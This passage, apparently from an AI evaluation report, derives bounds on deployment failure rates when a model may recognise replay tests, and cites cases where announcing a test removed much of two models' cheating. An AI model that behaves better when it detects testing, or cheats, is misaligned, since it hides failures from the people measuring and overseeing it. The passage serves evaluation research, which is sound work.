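A bound from replay needs a limit on how many failures recognition could hide. Let $R$ be the failure rate in deployment, and let $u$ be the share of those failures that would disappear in replay because the candidate recognises a test. If replay is otherwise faithful, it has a failure rate of at least $(1-u)R$. With an upper confidence bound $U$ on the replay rate, this gives

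$$R \le \frac{U}{1-u}$$

The inequality still holds if recognition also causes new failures, because those failures only raise the replay rate. The table applies it to 300,000 independent replays with no failures, which give a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the replay rate.

| Largest share of failures that recognition could hide | Upper bound on the deployment failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
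| 50% | 2 in 100,000 |
| 80% | 5 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 in 100,000 |
| 100% | No useful bound |

In the first example, the suite missed 98.9% of the failures. The share missed depends on which contexts the candidate recognises as tests, as well as how many. If it recognises 2% of replays, and these are no more likely than the others to lead to failures, at most about 2% of the failures disappear from the results. But all of them disappear if the recognised replays are exactly the contexts in which the candidate would have failed.

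The developer has to state a limit on $u$ for each kind of failure and give evidence for it. Results from a predecessor may be a poor guide to this limit. In peralice's experiment, announcing the test removed about 7% of Fable 5.1's cheating and 79% of Fable 5.2's. A developer who assumed the effect would stay the same would have multiplied Fable 5.2's measured rate by 1.08 instead of the correct factor of 4.9.

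The developer can also replay the logs through the candidate while suppressing its internal representation of being tested. If failures become more common, the failure rate from ordinary replay may underestimate the rate in deployment. If they don't, the developer may have suppressed the wrong representation. Most of the representations Anthropic tried suppressing in Opus 4.6 had little effect. Suppression can also change the model in other ways, so the altered model's failure rate isn't a bound on the original's.

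A live trial on randomly chosen requests needs no limit on $u$ for that traffic, provided the trial doesn't add cues of its own, such as a special system prompt or a visible grader. The developer can keep the grader hidden by grading the responses afterwards, outside the conversation.
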